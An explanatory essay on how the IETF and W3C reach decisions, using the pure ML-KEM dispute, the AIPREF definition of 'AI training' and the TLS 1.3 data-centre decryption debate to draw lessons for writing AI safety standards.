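# What contested internet security standards teach about writing AI safety protocols

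## How internet standards are made and what an AI safety standard is

A technical standard is a written specification that several parties agree to follow. Most internet standards are interoperability standards, which let systems built by different companies work together, so that a phone from one manufacturer can load a page from another company's server. Two organisations write many of them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an open body that writes protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is a membership body that writes standards for web pages and browsers.

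A safety standard, by contrast, is meant to limit the harm a system can do. Governments, companies and standards bodies are now drafting such standards for AI, and some related work takes place inside the IETF and the W3C. Both have already gone through disputes in which a technical rule settled a political question. Understanding those disputes requires knowing who decides what in each body.

### From draft to RFC at the IETF

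The IETF has no formal membership. Anyone may join its mailing lists and meetings, and people take part as individuals, not as delegates of their employers. More than 100 working groups draft the standards, according to *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, 2026). The IETF sorts these groups into seven areas, such as security, each under one or more Area Directors. A nominating committee selects the Area Directors and the IETF chair, who together form the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves standards.

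Salz's text and its companion, *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), are both drafts, and the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page listed them as unfinished in July 2026. They would replace rules from the 1990s, but they mostly consolidate those rules and later amendments. The outline of the procedure is much the same in the old rules and the proposed ones.

A proposal begins as an Internet-Draft. The IETF AIPREF Working Group's *An Unofficial Guide to Participating in the IETF* explains that individuals can post one at any time. A draft has no official standing and expires after six months without a change. So when a company announces that it has submitted a protocol to the IETF, it may mean only that an employee uploaded a document.

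If no existing group covers the subject, any individual can request a "birds of a feather" session, or BoF, at an IETF meeting, and an Area Director decides whether to hold it. Salz describes the session as a chance for "market research" and technical brainstorming. It may show that there is enough interest and focus for a working group, that there is interest but no workable plan, or that there is too little interest to continue. A topic normally gets one BoF, occasionally a second, and never a third.

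The next step is the charter, which defines the working group's task. The prospective chair negotiates it with the Area Director, and the Internet Architecture Board, a senior advisory committee, reviews the text. The steering group then posts it publicly for at least a week before deciding whether to approve it, ask for changes or decline it. Some of the criteria are effectively political. Interest must be broad enough that the group does not look like a single vendor's project. The Area Directors must also ask whether the plan is an open effort or an attempt to "bless" outside technology that IETF participants would have little influence over.

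A working group chair may reject or defer a contribution because it falls outside the scope of the group's charter. Whoever shapes the charter therefore shapes what later participants can usefully argue about.

Once the group exists, its chairs issue a call for adoption to ask whether participants want to start from a particular draft. After adoption, an editor must write down what the group has agreed, even if the editor would have preferred something else. Most of the work happens on a public mailing list, where the group must also review any new decision it reaches in a meeting. The chairs judge whether the group has reached rough consensus, which requires the group to consider and answer objections but not to satisfy all of them. When the text seems ready, the chairs can work with the Area Director to issue a working group last call for remaining objections.

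The working group then passes the document to the steering group, which announces another last call, this time to the whole IETF. It lasts at least two weeks, or four if the draft didn't come from a working group, and anyone may comment. The steering group can then approve the document, approve it with a different status, ask for changes or reject it, though Salz considers outright rejection unlikely for a working group's document. People who think the process went wrong can appeal. If the steering group approves the document, the RFC Editor publishes it as a numbered RFC.

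Not every RFC is a standard. Some are Informational or Experimental, and Salz and Bradner stress that these are not Internet Standards in any sense. A specification on the standards track starts as a Proposed Standard, usually with no requirement that anyone has built it. To become an Internet Standard, it needs at least two independent implementations that work with each other and are widely deployed. Companies routinely build on Proposed Standards, so a specification often becomes an Internet Standard long after companies have decided to use it, if it ever does.

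### From charter to Recommendation at the W3C

The W3C's members are organisations. Its November 2023 process document (W3C, 2023) gives each member one seat on an Advisory Committee, which reviews charters and finished specifications. A working group consists of people whom members designate, W3C staff (the "Team"), and Invited Experts. Invited Experts can be people whose employers are not W3C members, but the group's chair must pick them and the staff contact must agree. Working groups are meant to be small, typically under 15 people. Anyone can read and comment on the drafts or register a formal objection, which the W3C must record and decide on.

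New work at W3C starts when staff see enough interest and draft a charter with the members. Since 18 August 2025, this stage has included a formal refinement phase, in which the drafters must address comments before the Advisory Committee votes (W3C (2025)). In a talk that autumn, François Daoust of the W3C staff explained that earlier feedback helps to avoid "bad surprises" when nearly everyone already agrees (Daoust (2025), in *Process 2025*). The committee has at least 28 days to review a charter. The staff then assess whether the members have reached consensus and announce the decision.

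The specification moves through a series of public stages. The working group publishes a First Public Working Draft, with the Team's approval, and revises it in response to comments. At the next stage, Candidate Recommendation, the group gathers evidence that the specification works in practice. The Team asks, among other things, whether independent implementations work together and whether anyone other than the specification's authors has built one. If the working group, the Team and the Advisory Committee's review all support the result, the W3C publishes it as a Recommendation, its name for a finished standard. Before August 2025, the committee reviewed specifications at a separate stage, Proposed Recommendation, which the W3C has since removed.

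For most of the W3C's history, its Director, Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, had authority over this process. Under the rules set out in W3C (2018), which were the same on these points in 2017, the Director assessed consensus across the consortium, approved new groups, appointed their chairs and decided formal objections. He could delegate these tasks, and he acted after members and staff had given their views, but he formally had the final say on objections when the W3C settled its dispute over copy protection in 2017.

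The W3C tried out a replacement for the Director's role while he still held it, and removed the role from its process only in 2023. W3C (2023) explained that April why it had rejected the alternatives. It seemed unlikely to find a new Director able and respected enough to hold so much power. Staff lacked the legitimacy to decide alone and might favour sources of funding. A direct vote of the members would turn every objection into a political campaign. The W3C instead chose a Council of 21 people, made up of its Advisory Board, its Technical Architecture Group and its chief executive. Members elect the board and most of the architecture group. By November 2023 the process document no longer listed the chief executive as a Council member. Chartering passed to the Team, which had in practice been doing it for years.

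### Why companies follow rules that nobody enforces

Neither body can order anyone to use its standards. Salz and Bradner describe the internet as running on "voluntary adherence" to open protocols. Mark Nottingham, a long-time participant in both organisations, adds that neither formally tests products for conformance or tries to certify them (*Technical Standards Bodies are Regulators*, 2023).

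Companies follow the standards mainly because other companies do. A browser that used a private version of an encryption protocol could not open a secure connection to most websites, and its users would leave. Nottingham concludes that a widely adopted standard is mandatory in practice for anyone who wants to be on the internet. This pressure comes from existing adoption, so companies are under almost none to follow a new standard that nobody has adopted yet.

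Companies have other reasons to cooperate on standards. Participants in a W3C working group commit to license relevant patents without royalties, so a company that builds to the standard faces less legal risk. Competition law in many places also tolerates cooperation between rivals on standards. Nottingham (2024) observes in *Are Internet Standards Competitive or Collaborative?* that firms can share the common layer and compete on the products they build on top.

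Voluntary adoption also gives power to those who don't take part. In *Standards*, Nottingham writes that "the biggest power move may be to avoid playing the game". One example is Do Not Track, a signal that browsers could send to websites to show that a user did not want to be tracked. Websites that ignored the signal still worked normally. Nottingham attributes the specification's failure to voluntary adoption and to the participants' inability to agree on what the term meant.

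### The three disputes

The Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol encrypts the connection between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. Version 1.3, which the IETF published in 2018, removed an older method of setting up encryption keys. Some companies had relied on that method to decrypt and inspect traffic inside their own networks with middleboxes, which are devices that sit between two communicating computers. The question was whether the new standard should give middleboxes a way to read encrypted traffic.

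Copy protection in the browser restricts what a viewer can do with a film or song, usually by keeping it encrypted until an approved component plays it. The W3C's specification, Encrypted Media Extensions, defines how a web page communicates with that component but leaves the component's design to its makers. The W3C had to decide whether HTML, the language of web pages, should support copy protection and, if so, whether security researchers who examined it should get legal protection. Nottingham wrote in 2024 that many people were still bitter about the outcome.

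The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into the numeric address that computers use. A server called a resolver answers queries for these addresses. Traditionally, the user's internet provider or employer chose the resolver and could see every name the user looked up. DNS over HTTPS, a 2018 IETF protocol, encrypts the queries and makes it easy for a browser to send them to a different resolver. People fought over whether the local network's resolver or one picked by the browser's maker should answer the encrypted queries, but few objected to encryption itself.

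### Four things that go by the name of AI safety standard

The phrase "AI safety standard" covers documents that have little in common. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) borrows a classification by purpose: terminology, management processes, measurement, product testing, and interfaces. It also merges measurement with testing. For a comparison with the internet, it helps to do the same, leave out terminology, and split interfaces into protocols and signals. The resulting four kinds are management processes, measurement and testing, protocols, and signals.

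**Protocols** govern how AI agents (systems that take actions on a user's behalf) deal with tools, websites and one another. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is working on a current example. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes the group's task as cryptographic authentication for automated programs that visit websites. This would let a website verify which operator's program is making a request instead of accepting the program's stated identity without proof. It is an internet protocol in the full sense because both sides must implement compatible methods. If they do not, the check fails at once and both can detect the failure.

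**Machine-readable signals and records** put a statement into a common format so that other software can read it. The IETF's AI Preferences group, AIPREF, is writing a way for publishers to state whether AI developers may use their content, for instance in training. The statement can be sent with a web page or placed in robots.txt, a file in which websites leave instructions for crawlers. Flanagan notes that the group does not try to enforce these preferences or to determine whether anyone has respected them. AIPREF deals more with control over content than with dangerous systems, but a shared format for an AI agent's activity log would be the same kind of standard. Like internet protocols, these standards require a common syntax, but a recipient can read the signal correctly and still disregard it, as many websites did with Do Not Track.

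**Methods for testing models** specify how to measure what a system does. The main international venue is a joint subcommittee of two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It has published documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks, which is roughly whether a network keeps giving sound answers when its inputs change. Unlike in the IETF, national delegations have equal votes, and readers must pay for most of the finished standards. Like the conformance tests that engineers run on protocol software, a testing method should give two laboratories the same result for the same system. But a conformance test checks a product against an existing specification, and for many AI risks nobody has yet settled what the correct behaviour is. A developer who uses a private test instead also doesn't lose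 the ability to connect to other systems.

**Management and reporting requirements** tell an organisation who should assess risks, what to record and whom to inform after an incident. A well-known example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These documents resemble internet protocols least. They regulate people's conduct and don't require machines to interoperate, so a company can fall short for years without outsiders noticing unless somebody inspects it. They may also gain more formal force than any RFC, because lawmakers can make a voluntary standard binding by referring to it in regulation.

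A single safety measure may need several kinds of standard. Suppose a regulator wants developers to report serious incidents involving agents. The duty to report is a management requirement, the report needs a record format, and tracing an incident to a particular operator's agent may require an authentication protocol. The IETF could plausibly write the protocol and the format, but it has no means of imposing the duty to report.

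## How rough consensus is judged

An IETF working group chair reads the mailing list, listens to the meetings and then declares whether the group has reached rough consensus, without counting ballots. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), published as RFC 7282, explains in detail how a chair should decide. IETF participants agreed that its principles were approximately right, but Resnick concedes that many IETF practices don't match them. The RFC is Informational and changes no procedure, so a chair who departs from it does not break a rule just by doing so.

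### Objections instead of votes

One reason the IETF does not vote is that it has no membership, so nobody can say who would be entitled to vote. Resnick also thinks voting leads to worse technical decisions, because a majority can outvote the people who noticed a flaw and leave it in place.

Resnick describes a chair who asks whether everyone is OK with data format A. Several people object. The chair asks about format B, even more people object, and the chair concludes that the group is deadlocked. The chair's mistake was to look for agreement, since every engineering choice has drawbacks and somebody will always prefer a different one. Resnick would have the chair ask, "Can anyone not live with choice A?", and then ask for reasons. People who merely prefer B can usually live with A. Someone who believes A cannot work will explain why, and the group can examine the claim.

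Resnick never formally defines a technical objection, but in his examples the objector explains why the design would fail or fall short of its requirements, and other engineers can check the explanation. The group must address such an objection, which means understanding, weighing and answering it, but it need not accommodate the objection by changing the design.

Suppose an objector calls protocol X a hack and says protocol Y is cleaner and easier to code. The others agree that Y is more elegant, but they already have a lot of working code similar to X and think an untested design is the bigger risk. Resnick thinks the chair can declare rough consensus for X even though the objector remains unconvinced, because the group has knowingly accepted a less elegant design for a stated reason.

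Before declaring rough consensus despite an objection, the chair must decide that the group took the objection seriously and examined the consequences of leaving the design unchanged. The result must also still meet the technical requirements of the work. The chair relies on their own technical judgement to decide this, and the objector is owed a reasoned explanation. Replies that simply call the objection invalid don't provide one, however many there are, because they amount only to a vote.

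An objector's silence doesn't establish rough consensus either. People sometimes give up because they are tired of arguing, even though the flaw they pointed out is still there. Resnick is harsher about trades in which two people each drop an objection to the other's proposal, which leaves the group with two unresolved problems.

Humming is the IETF's best-known substitute for a show of hands. The chair asks those in favour of an option to hum, then those against. The IETF uses humming partly because nobody can count a hum precisely. Resnick wants chairs to use it to find out where to start a discussion. If one option gets a much louder hum, the chair can invite its critics to explain what is wrong with it. He warns that the wording and even the order of the questions can change the result, and that a poll at the end of a discussion easily turns into a vote.

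IETF chairs have inherited two conflicting ideas about rough consensus. Resnick says that no percentage can establish it, which departs from the IETF's older rules. A 1994 text said that the "dominant view" of a group should prevail. The 1998 version added that 51 percent was too little for rough consensus and 99 percent was more than enough, which suggests that consensus depends on the percentage in favor.

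### A hundred against five

Resnick uses two hypothetical cases to show how far this goes. In the first, a working group has more than 100 active participants, and nearly all of them like a new protocol. Five object that it will congest the network because it has no way to slow down when traffic builds up. Nobody replies to them. At last call, 100 people write that the document is ready. Resnick says there is not even rough consensus, because the group ignored the objection. If the group had discussed congestion and given a sound reason to go ahead anyway, five objectors would not have been enough to stop it.

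In the second case, the reverse of the first, half a dozen experts do all the work in a small group. One of them proposes replacing a well-known algorithm with an elegant new one that runs especially well on the proposer's hardware. The others answer that the existing algorithm is widely deployed and works acceptably on the same hardware. The proposer recruits 100 people, mostly colleagues, to post messages in favour of the new algorithm. The chair asks each of them for further information and gets no answer. The chair may then declare rough consensus for the existing algorithm, even though about five people support it and more than 100 oppose it.

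Judging consensus by reasons instead of headcount protects a group from anyone who can recruit a crowd. It also gives the chair a lot of power, since the chair decides which reasons have been answered. Resnick admits that the second case would be very hard to sort out on appeal.

### The appeals ladder

The IETF's *Internet Standards Process* (RFC 2026, 1996) gives participants the right to appeal. A participant can complain that the working group did not adequately consider their views, or that it made a technical choice that puts the quality of its work at risk. The complaint goes first to the group's chairs, then to the Area Director, then to the whole steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB).

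The IAB makes the final decision on whether people followed the standards procedures. It can recommend an action to the steering group, but it cannot make decisions reserved for that group. People have two months to appeal after a decision becomes public. If they believe the procedures themselves are unfair, they can appeal to the trustees of the Internet Society, the IETF's parent non-profit.

On 1 October 2025 the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) tightened its rules for appeals (IESG, 2025). An appeal must name the disputed decision, the grounds and the remedy sought. It must avoid speculation, personal accusations and claims about other people's intentions. If it contains a legal claim, the IESG will not process any of it and will refer the sender to the IETF's legal address. Those who decide an appeal need not publish their deliberations. A person can appeal a refusal to process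 an appeal.

### One key exchange or two

A dispute in the TLS working group has tested this process. Before a browser and a website can encrypt anything, they must agree on a secret key over a network that others can watch. The usual older method is X25519, in which each side sends a public value and combines the other's public value with its own private value. A large enough quantum computer could work out the secret from the public values. An eavesdropper can therefore record traffic today and decrypt it if such a machine is ever built.

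ML-KEM is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. The browser creates a public key and a private key, and sends the public one to the website. The website uses it to produce a shared secret and a ciphertext, and sends back the ciphertext. The browser then uses its private key to recover the same secret from the ciphertext. The method's security relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST standardised ML-KEM in August 2024.

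A hybrid key exchange runs both methods and uses both secrets, so an eavesdropper must break both. A non-hybrid, or "pure", exchange uses ML-KEM's secret alone. Hybrid ML-KEM already protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, according to Cloudflare figures cited in Kernel-Error's *Post-Quantum-TLS wird ernst* (2026). The IETF has since published the hybrid groups as RFC 10024. The TLS group disagrees about whether to also publish a specification for the pure version.

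### Three last calls

On 1 April 2025, the chairs, Joseph Salowey and Sean Turner, asked whether the group wanted to adopt the cryptographer Deirdre Connolly's draft on pure ML-KEM. Two weeks later they announced that it did. Daniel J. Bernstein, the cryptographer who designed the curve behind X25519, disputed their conclusion and began appealing to successively higher bodies. The steering group answered one appeal in October 2025. It also asked for an evaluation of the adoption call, which supported the chairs' conclusion. The IAB answered another appeal in January 2026 and denied a further one on 30 June, according to the security consultant Marin Ivezic (*Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, 2026).

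The first working group last call ended in November 2025. Salowey (2025) told the mailing list that the largest number of participants wanted to publish the draft as it stood, a significant number wanted changes first, and a "small, but vocal" number did not want it published at all. He and Turner ruled that there was no consensus to publish it unchanged, and asked Connolly to add text on the reasons to prefer a hybrid. The larger side lost because it had not yet answered an objection, which is close to Resnick's first case.

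A second last call ran from 12 to 27 February 2026. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs the cryptography firm Symbolic Software, asked the chairs to treat his objection as blocking. David Adrian, another participant, replied that "Rough consensus is not veto-based" (the exchange appears in Kobeissi, 2026). According to Resnick, an objection blocks a document until the group has answered it, but the objector doesn't decide when it has been answered.

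Nico Williams (2026) had argued against adopting the draft, but the group adopted it and the appeals failed. He thought people could not then hold up publication because they wanted a different outcome to the adoption call. His argument shows how much an early decision can matter. Adoption is supposed to mean only that a group will start from a text, but in practice it shifted the burden onto those who wanted no text.

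The February call did not lead to publication. In a March thread with Preuß Mattsson (2026), Daniel Apon wrote that the chairs were planning a narrower call on the changed passages. He urged them to ask the wider question again.

On 24 June, the chairs asked, "Should the working group publish a document specifying stand alone ML-KEM?" (Salowey 2026, *WG Last Call*). If there was no rough consensus, the group would drop the draft. The chairs asked people to say whether they supported publication and not to discuss it further, since most of the arguments had already come up many times.

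They also explained why a third call was justified:

- The group had agreed to mark the main hybrid, X25519MLKEM768, as recommended in the public registry of TLS options, and to leave pure ML-KEM without that mark.
- A revision of TLS 1.3 would forbid the reuse of key shares across connections, which answered a privacy concern.
- Kobeissi had updated a formal model of TLS 1.3. It supported other work finding that exchanges such as ML-KEM are secure in the protocol, and that hybrids stay secure if one component fails.
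- Three other standards bodies, including 3GPP, which writes mobile phone standards, wanted a stable document to refer to.

On 19 July Salowey declared rough consensus to publish. Ivezic reports that more people supported publication than opposed it, and that Salowey said raw counts alone did not establish consensus. The chairs put support among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise at "roughly 7/10". Within hours, Fabiana Da Pieve, a European Commission official, asked for the numbers and how they had been weighed. Salowey answered that the emails were public, that no threshold defined rough consensus, and that the chairs would release no further analysis.

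### Bernstein's case and the replies

Bernstein makes two arguments, one about security and one about procedure. On security, he argues that a hybrid limits the damage if ML-KEM turns out to be weak or is implemented badly. Ivezic notes that nobody on Bernstein's side claims ML-KEM is broken today. His side says that dropping the second method adds risk for little benefit, and that an attacker who later broke ML-KEM could decrypt every session already recorded that relied on it alone.

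Bernstein denies that the group ever had consensus to adopt the draft. In an April 2026 paper (cr.yp.to, 2026), he compares the official claims with the messages sent during the adoption call and says that officials overstated the support and understated the opposition. He wants a formal correction, and he wants the IETF to undo the adoption and everything that followed from it. In *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus*, Bernstein (2026) refiles a complaint he first filed on 23 December 2025 and says the rules require the steering group to try to resolve it, without exception.

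He also suspects improper influence. He began his blog series on the subject by asking whether an attacker could "simply purchase standardization of weakened cryptography", and by August the series had reached *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) both protects US government systems and spies on foreign ones, and it publishes a set of approved algorithms, CNSA 2.0, for national security systems. An appeal under the 2025 rules cannot include his suspicion, whether or not it is justified, because the rules exclude claims about intentions.

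Paul Wouters, then an Area Director, replied publicly in October 2025. Bernstein quotes him as raising the possibility that more than 30 participants, both chairs, the steering group and the IAB "are all corrupt and only djb is right". This is an effective reply to a claim of corruption, but a weak defence of rough consensus, because it relies on how many people disagree with Bernstein and doesn't address what he said.

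The draft's supporters have better answers. In slides for the IETF, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, Connolly said that TLS lacked a purely post-quantum option, which would avoid the extra logic needed to combine two methods and serve users who must comply with CNSA 2.0. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, argued that the document would merely give people who had already chosen pure ML-KEM a stable description of how to use it.

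John Preuß Mattsson of Ericsson gave a more specific reason in the thread that Salowey closed in December 2025. Some middleboxes fail when the first message of a TLS connection doesn't fit in a single packet. The smallest version of ML-KEM needs 800 bytes for its key and usually fits, while the standard hybrid needs 1,216 and often doesn't. A hybrid with the smallest version would need only 832 bytes. He wrote that he had argued for one, and would have argued harder if he had understood then that it could help with middleboxes. By late 2025 he thought this smaller hybrid would take several more years to reach the long-term releases of OpenSSL, the encryption software that much infrastructure relies on.

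His figures also support the other side. X25519 adds 32 bytes to ML-KEM, so message size is a poor reason to leave it out.

The revised draft, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), makes some concessions. It now states that a hybrid remains secure as long as one of its components is unbroken, and tells implementers to weigh their own constraints. It also includes the definition of the registry mark "N", which pure ML-KEM will carry. Under that definition, the IETF has made no statement about whether the method is suitable, and the mark means "only that no consensus exists". The group has thus declared rough consensus to publish instructions for the method without declaring consensus that it is suitable.

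The chairs did well at first by Resnick's standard. They refused to let the larger side win in December 2025, obtained changes, and could show that at least one critic, Muhammad Usama Sardar, no longer had technical objections. The main remaining objection resembled Resnick's example of protocols X and Y. Everyone understood that a pure exchange gives up a layer of protection, and a group can accept this for an optional method.

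The last step is harder to defend. A yes-or-no question with a request not to discuss it is the kind of closing poll Resnick warns about. The chairs had some reason to give more weight to established participants and experts, because a public campaign can fill a mailing list with newcomers, as in Resnick's second case. But his remedy is to ask newcomers for their reasons, not to hold a vote among experts. Tanja Lange, an established cryptographer, wrote on 6 July that nobody had addressed any of her concerns. Ivezic thinks the decision to publish is defensible but faults the chairs for giving no reproducible account of how they chose the expert group or why they judged each main objection answered. His criticism is fair, because a written answer to each of those objections would have been more useful than the fraction.

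There was also less room for compromise than the three rounds suggest, because editing the draft could satisfy people who wanted better warnings but not people who wanted no document at all. Other groups have had to make the same choice, and the IETF's standard for lattice cryptography in OpenPGP, a system for encrypting email, permits only hybrids.

The steering group opened the final, IETF-wide *Last Call* (2026) on 30 July, with comments due by 13 August and a decision planned within weeks. Alexey Melnikov, who reviewed the text for the IETF's security directorate, had no concerns about it progressing. He said that he is not a cryptographer and that judging consensus wasn't his job (Melnikov, in *draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review*). The working group's September copy was still an Internet-Draft, due to expire on 21 March 2027, and was intended to become an Informational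 RFC.

### New findings about the cryptography

New results have since given reasons to doubt both sides' premises. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results found by an unreleased AI model (The Record, *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, December 2026). Three of them support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new quantum attack on certain structured-lattice problems. ML-KEM also uses structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break ML-KEM, but it expects the attack to improve (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, November 2026).

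The new attack strengthens the case for hybrids, because opponents of the draft had argued that lattice methods might still be vulnerable to unexpected attacks. Supporters can reply that the attack, though serious, did not break ML-KEM, and that most of the new results were reassuring.

Then, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, December 2026). They named no algorithms and said that the newer US post-quantum standards were unaffected. This fits the supporters' view that the older methods are becoming obsolete. But nobody outside a small group knows whether the older half of the TLS hybrids is affected. Even if it were, ML-KEM would still protect a hybrid. The older half would add less security, and the argument for removing it would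 be about overhead and complexity.

The findings also increase the pressure to move quickly. According to Kernel-Error, the NSA advised operators and suppliers of US national security systems in early December to speed up their migration and insist on CNSA 2.0 in new purchases. Some of those buyers may want the pure option. Germany's cybersecurity agency, by contrast, plans to recommend two of the hybrid groups. The working group closed its last call months before any of this, so it has not yet weighed the new results. By Resnick's reasoning, an objector who raises them brings new information and deserves an answer.

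### Defining "AI training"

The IETF's AI Preferences group, AIPREF, has a task that looks much simpler. It has to define terms such as "AI training" before publishers can signal which uses they permit. The group's last call failed, and it went back to basic definitions. In 2026 it narrowed its scope, and the standard was still unfinished when Flanagan described it that year.

Part of the difficulty is technical, because a term in such a vocabulary has to mean the same thing to the person who writes the signal and to the software that reads it. For example, a search engine might use an article to write a short answer above its links. It may not have trained any model on the article, yet the reader may no longer need to visit the publisher's site. Does a signal that forbids training but allows search permit this? Engineers can make progress on such questions by listing cases and checking whether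 a definition sorts them consistently. An objection that a definition puts the same activity in two categories is the kind Resnick wants a chair to look for.

Even if the group finds a definition that sorts every case cleanly, a publisher who earns money from visits still has a reason to want the written answer counted as an AI use, so that the publisher can refuse it with one signal. The search company has a reason to count it as search, because a publisher who refuses search disappears from the results. They would understand each other and still disagree, and more discussion would not reveal a flaw in either definition, because each does what its supporters want.

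Conflicting interests therefore seem to be the deeper obstacle, although they appear on the mailing list as arguments about wording. The TLS dispute also involved interests, such as the demands of government buyers, but it was mainly about how likely ML-KEM is to fail and how burdensome it would be to guard against that. Evidence can change people's minds about both.

Rough consensus can help with a conflict of interests. By requiring reasons, a chair can expose an objection that is really a commercial preference, and can stop one company from blocking everyone else. The group can also split a disputed term into narrower ones and let each publisher choose, so it doesn't have to decide which uses are fair. But the chair cannot decide how much a publisher's income should count against a developer's access to data, because neither the charter nor engineering experience provides a basis for that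 decision.

Overruling people also has less effect in AIPREF than it did in the TLS group. The registry already has code points for pure ML-KEM and some software supports it, so anyone who wants to use it can, whatever its opponents think. If AIPREF's chairs declared rough consensus for a definition over the AI developers' objections, the developers could ignore the signal, as many websites ignored Do Not Track. AIPREF therefore needs more agreement from the companies it hopes to influence than the IETF's rule requires.

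## TLS 1.3 and the request for readable traffic

In late 2016, long before the TLS working group argued about ML-KEM, operators of large corporate data centres told the IETF that TLS 1.3 would stop them from reading encrypted traffic on their own networks, and asked for a way to keep doing it. The working group spent more than a year on this question about key exchange but never agreed to take up the work. ETSI, a European standards body, then published a specification that did much of what the operators wanted.

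### How a copied key opens recorded traffic

Earlier versions of TLS let a browser and a server agree on a secret using RSA encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The browser picks a random secret, encrypts it with the server's public key and sends it. The server decrypts the secret, and both sides derive the session keys from it.

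A server keeps the same RSA key pair for a long time. If the company copies the private key to a monitoring device, the device can decrypt the secret sent at the start of each connection, as the server does, and then read everything that follows. The device can work from a recording made last month and doesn't have to sit in the path of the traffic, so engineers call the technique passive or out-of-band decryption. A thief who has recorded the traffic and later steals the key can do the same.

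Diffie-Hellman key exchange, of which X25519 is a modern form, can prevent this. A toy version uses the prime 23 and the base 5, both public. The server picks the secret 6 and publishes 5⁶ mod 23 = 8, the remainder after dividing 5⁶ by 23. A client picks the secret 15 and publishes 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19. The server raises the client's number to the power of its own secret and gets 19⁶ mod 23 = 2. The client does the same with the server's number and also gets 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2. They now share the key 2, which neither sent. An eavesdropper could find these secrets by trying every possibility, but TLS uses values far too large for that.

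Suppose a second client publishes 10. If the server still uses 6 as its secret, the shared key is 10⁶ mod 23 = 6, which matches the secret only by coincidence. A monitor that holds the server's secret can compute both clients' keys from the numbers they published. If the server picks a new secret for the second client, say 9, the monitor computes the wrong key for that client.

| Server's secret | Server publishes | Client publishes | Shared key | Monitor holding 6 computes |
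|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 19 | 2 | 2 |
| 6, reused | 8 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 9, fresh | 11 | 10 | 20 | 6, which is wrong |

Once both sides delete their secrets, nobody can recompute the key from a recording, a property called forward secrecy. A TLS 1.3 server still has a long-term private key, but normally uses it only to prove its identity, so someone who steals it cannot decrypt old sessions. Forward secrecy also stops the operators' monitoring devices from working.

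### What the operators wanted

Steve Fenter and Jason Witty brought the problem to the IETF's meeting in Seoul on 15 November 2016. Their slides, *TLS Visibility Inside the Data Center* (Fenter and Witty, 2016), showed a complex network of firewalls, load balancers and servers behind a single internet-facing application, one of 1,500. They wanted the working group to put some solution for enterprises into the TLS 1.3 specification, but they didn't ask for RSA back. They wanted experts to study the solution and products to work together, and they said that vendors would not build one unless it was part of an IETF standard.

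The cryptographer Matthew Green had posted a candidate two weeks earlier, *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (Green, 2016). By July 2017 he had four co-authors, and the draft's intended status had changed from Informational to standards track. This version (Green, Droms and colleagues, 2017) proposed that servers inside a data centre reuse a key, as the toy server does when it keeps using 6. A central key manager would generate a "static" Diffie-Hellman key pair and send it to the servers and to authorised monitoring devices. A customer's browser would still get a fresh key, because its connection would end at a load balancer on the edge of the network, and only connections behind the load balancer would use the static key.

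The client software needed no changes, since a reused public value looks like a fresh one. Green and colleagues counted this as an advantage. They acknowledged that the change was "a deliberate weakening of some security properties" and advised operators to replace the keys regularly. If an operator changed the key every week, a thief who stole one key could read a week of traffic instead of years of it.

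Fenter (2018), in *Why Enterprises Need Out-of-Band TLS Decryption*, set out the operators' reasons at length, and much of his case is about finding faults. A customer's request may pass through a dozen devices. Many of them replace the sender's address with their own, and some put several customers' requests on one connection. To find where a transaction failed, an analyst looks for the same user or session ID at each layer, but those IDs are encrypted. Logs often don't help, because programmers can't write log messages for bugs they don't know about. Fenter also described applications that return a success code with an error message in the body.

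Fenter also gave legal reasons. US rules require national banks to watch for and report abuse by insiders, and the payment card industry requires intrusion detection around systems that hold card data. He pointed out that a suspected employee controls their own computer, so a bank can't rely on it to report on them and is better off monitoring the network.

Operators could put proxies in the traffic's path to decrypt and re-encrypt it. Fenter objected that each device delays every packet by one to three milliseconds, that the total cost could reach millions of dollars, and that a device failure interrupts the traffic. Servers could export each session's keys to the monitoring tools, but Green and colleagues expected a large company to have billions of keys. Russ Housley, a co-author of the draft and a former IETF chair, warned that without some authorised access, companies with regulatory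 duties would have to send plaintext inside the data centre.

### The case against

Eric Mill (2017) replied to Housley on the mailing list that companies could avoid both static keys and plaintext, and keep forward secrecy, by sending traffic through trusted proxies that logged the same data. He accepted that this would be harder than using their existing equipment, but didn't think the difficulty justified standardising something that "can plainly be used for wiretapping".

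The most common worry was that nobody could keep the method inside data centres. A server on the public internet could reuse its key in the same way and give copies to a government or anyone else. Green's design recommended using static keys only behind the load balancer, but nothing in the protocol would enforce this. A customer whose browser connected to a public server with a static key would see an ordinary TLS 1.3 connection.

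The operators wanted to read traffic, but a monitor with the static key could also interfere with it. Daniel Kahn Gillmor of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) explained in *TLS clients should reject static Diffie-Hellman* (Gillmor, 2018) that whoever holds the key can derive all the secrets of a session. They could therefore alter messages without either side noticing, or resume a client's old session and impersonate the client to the server.

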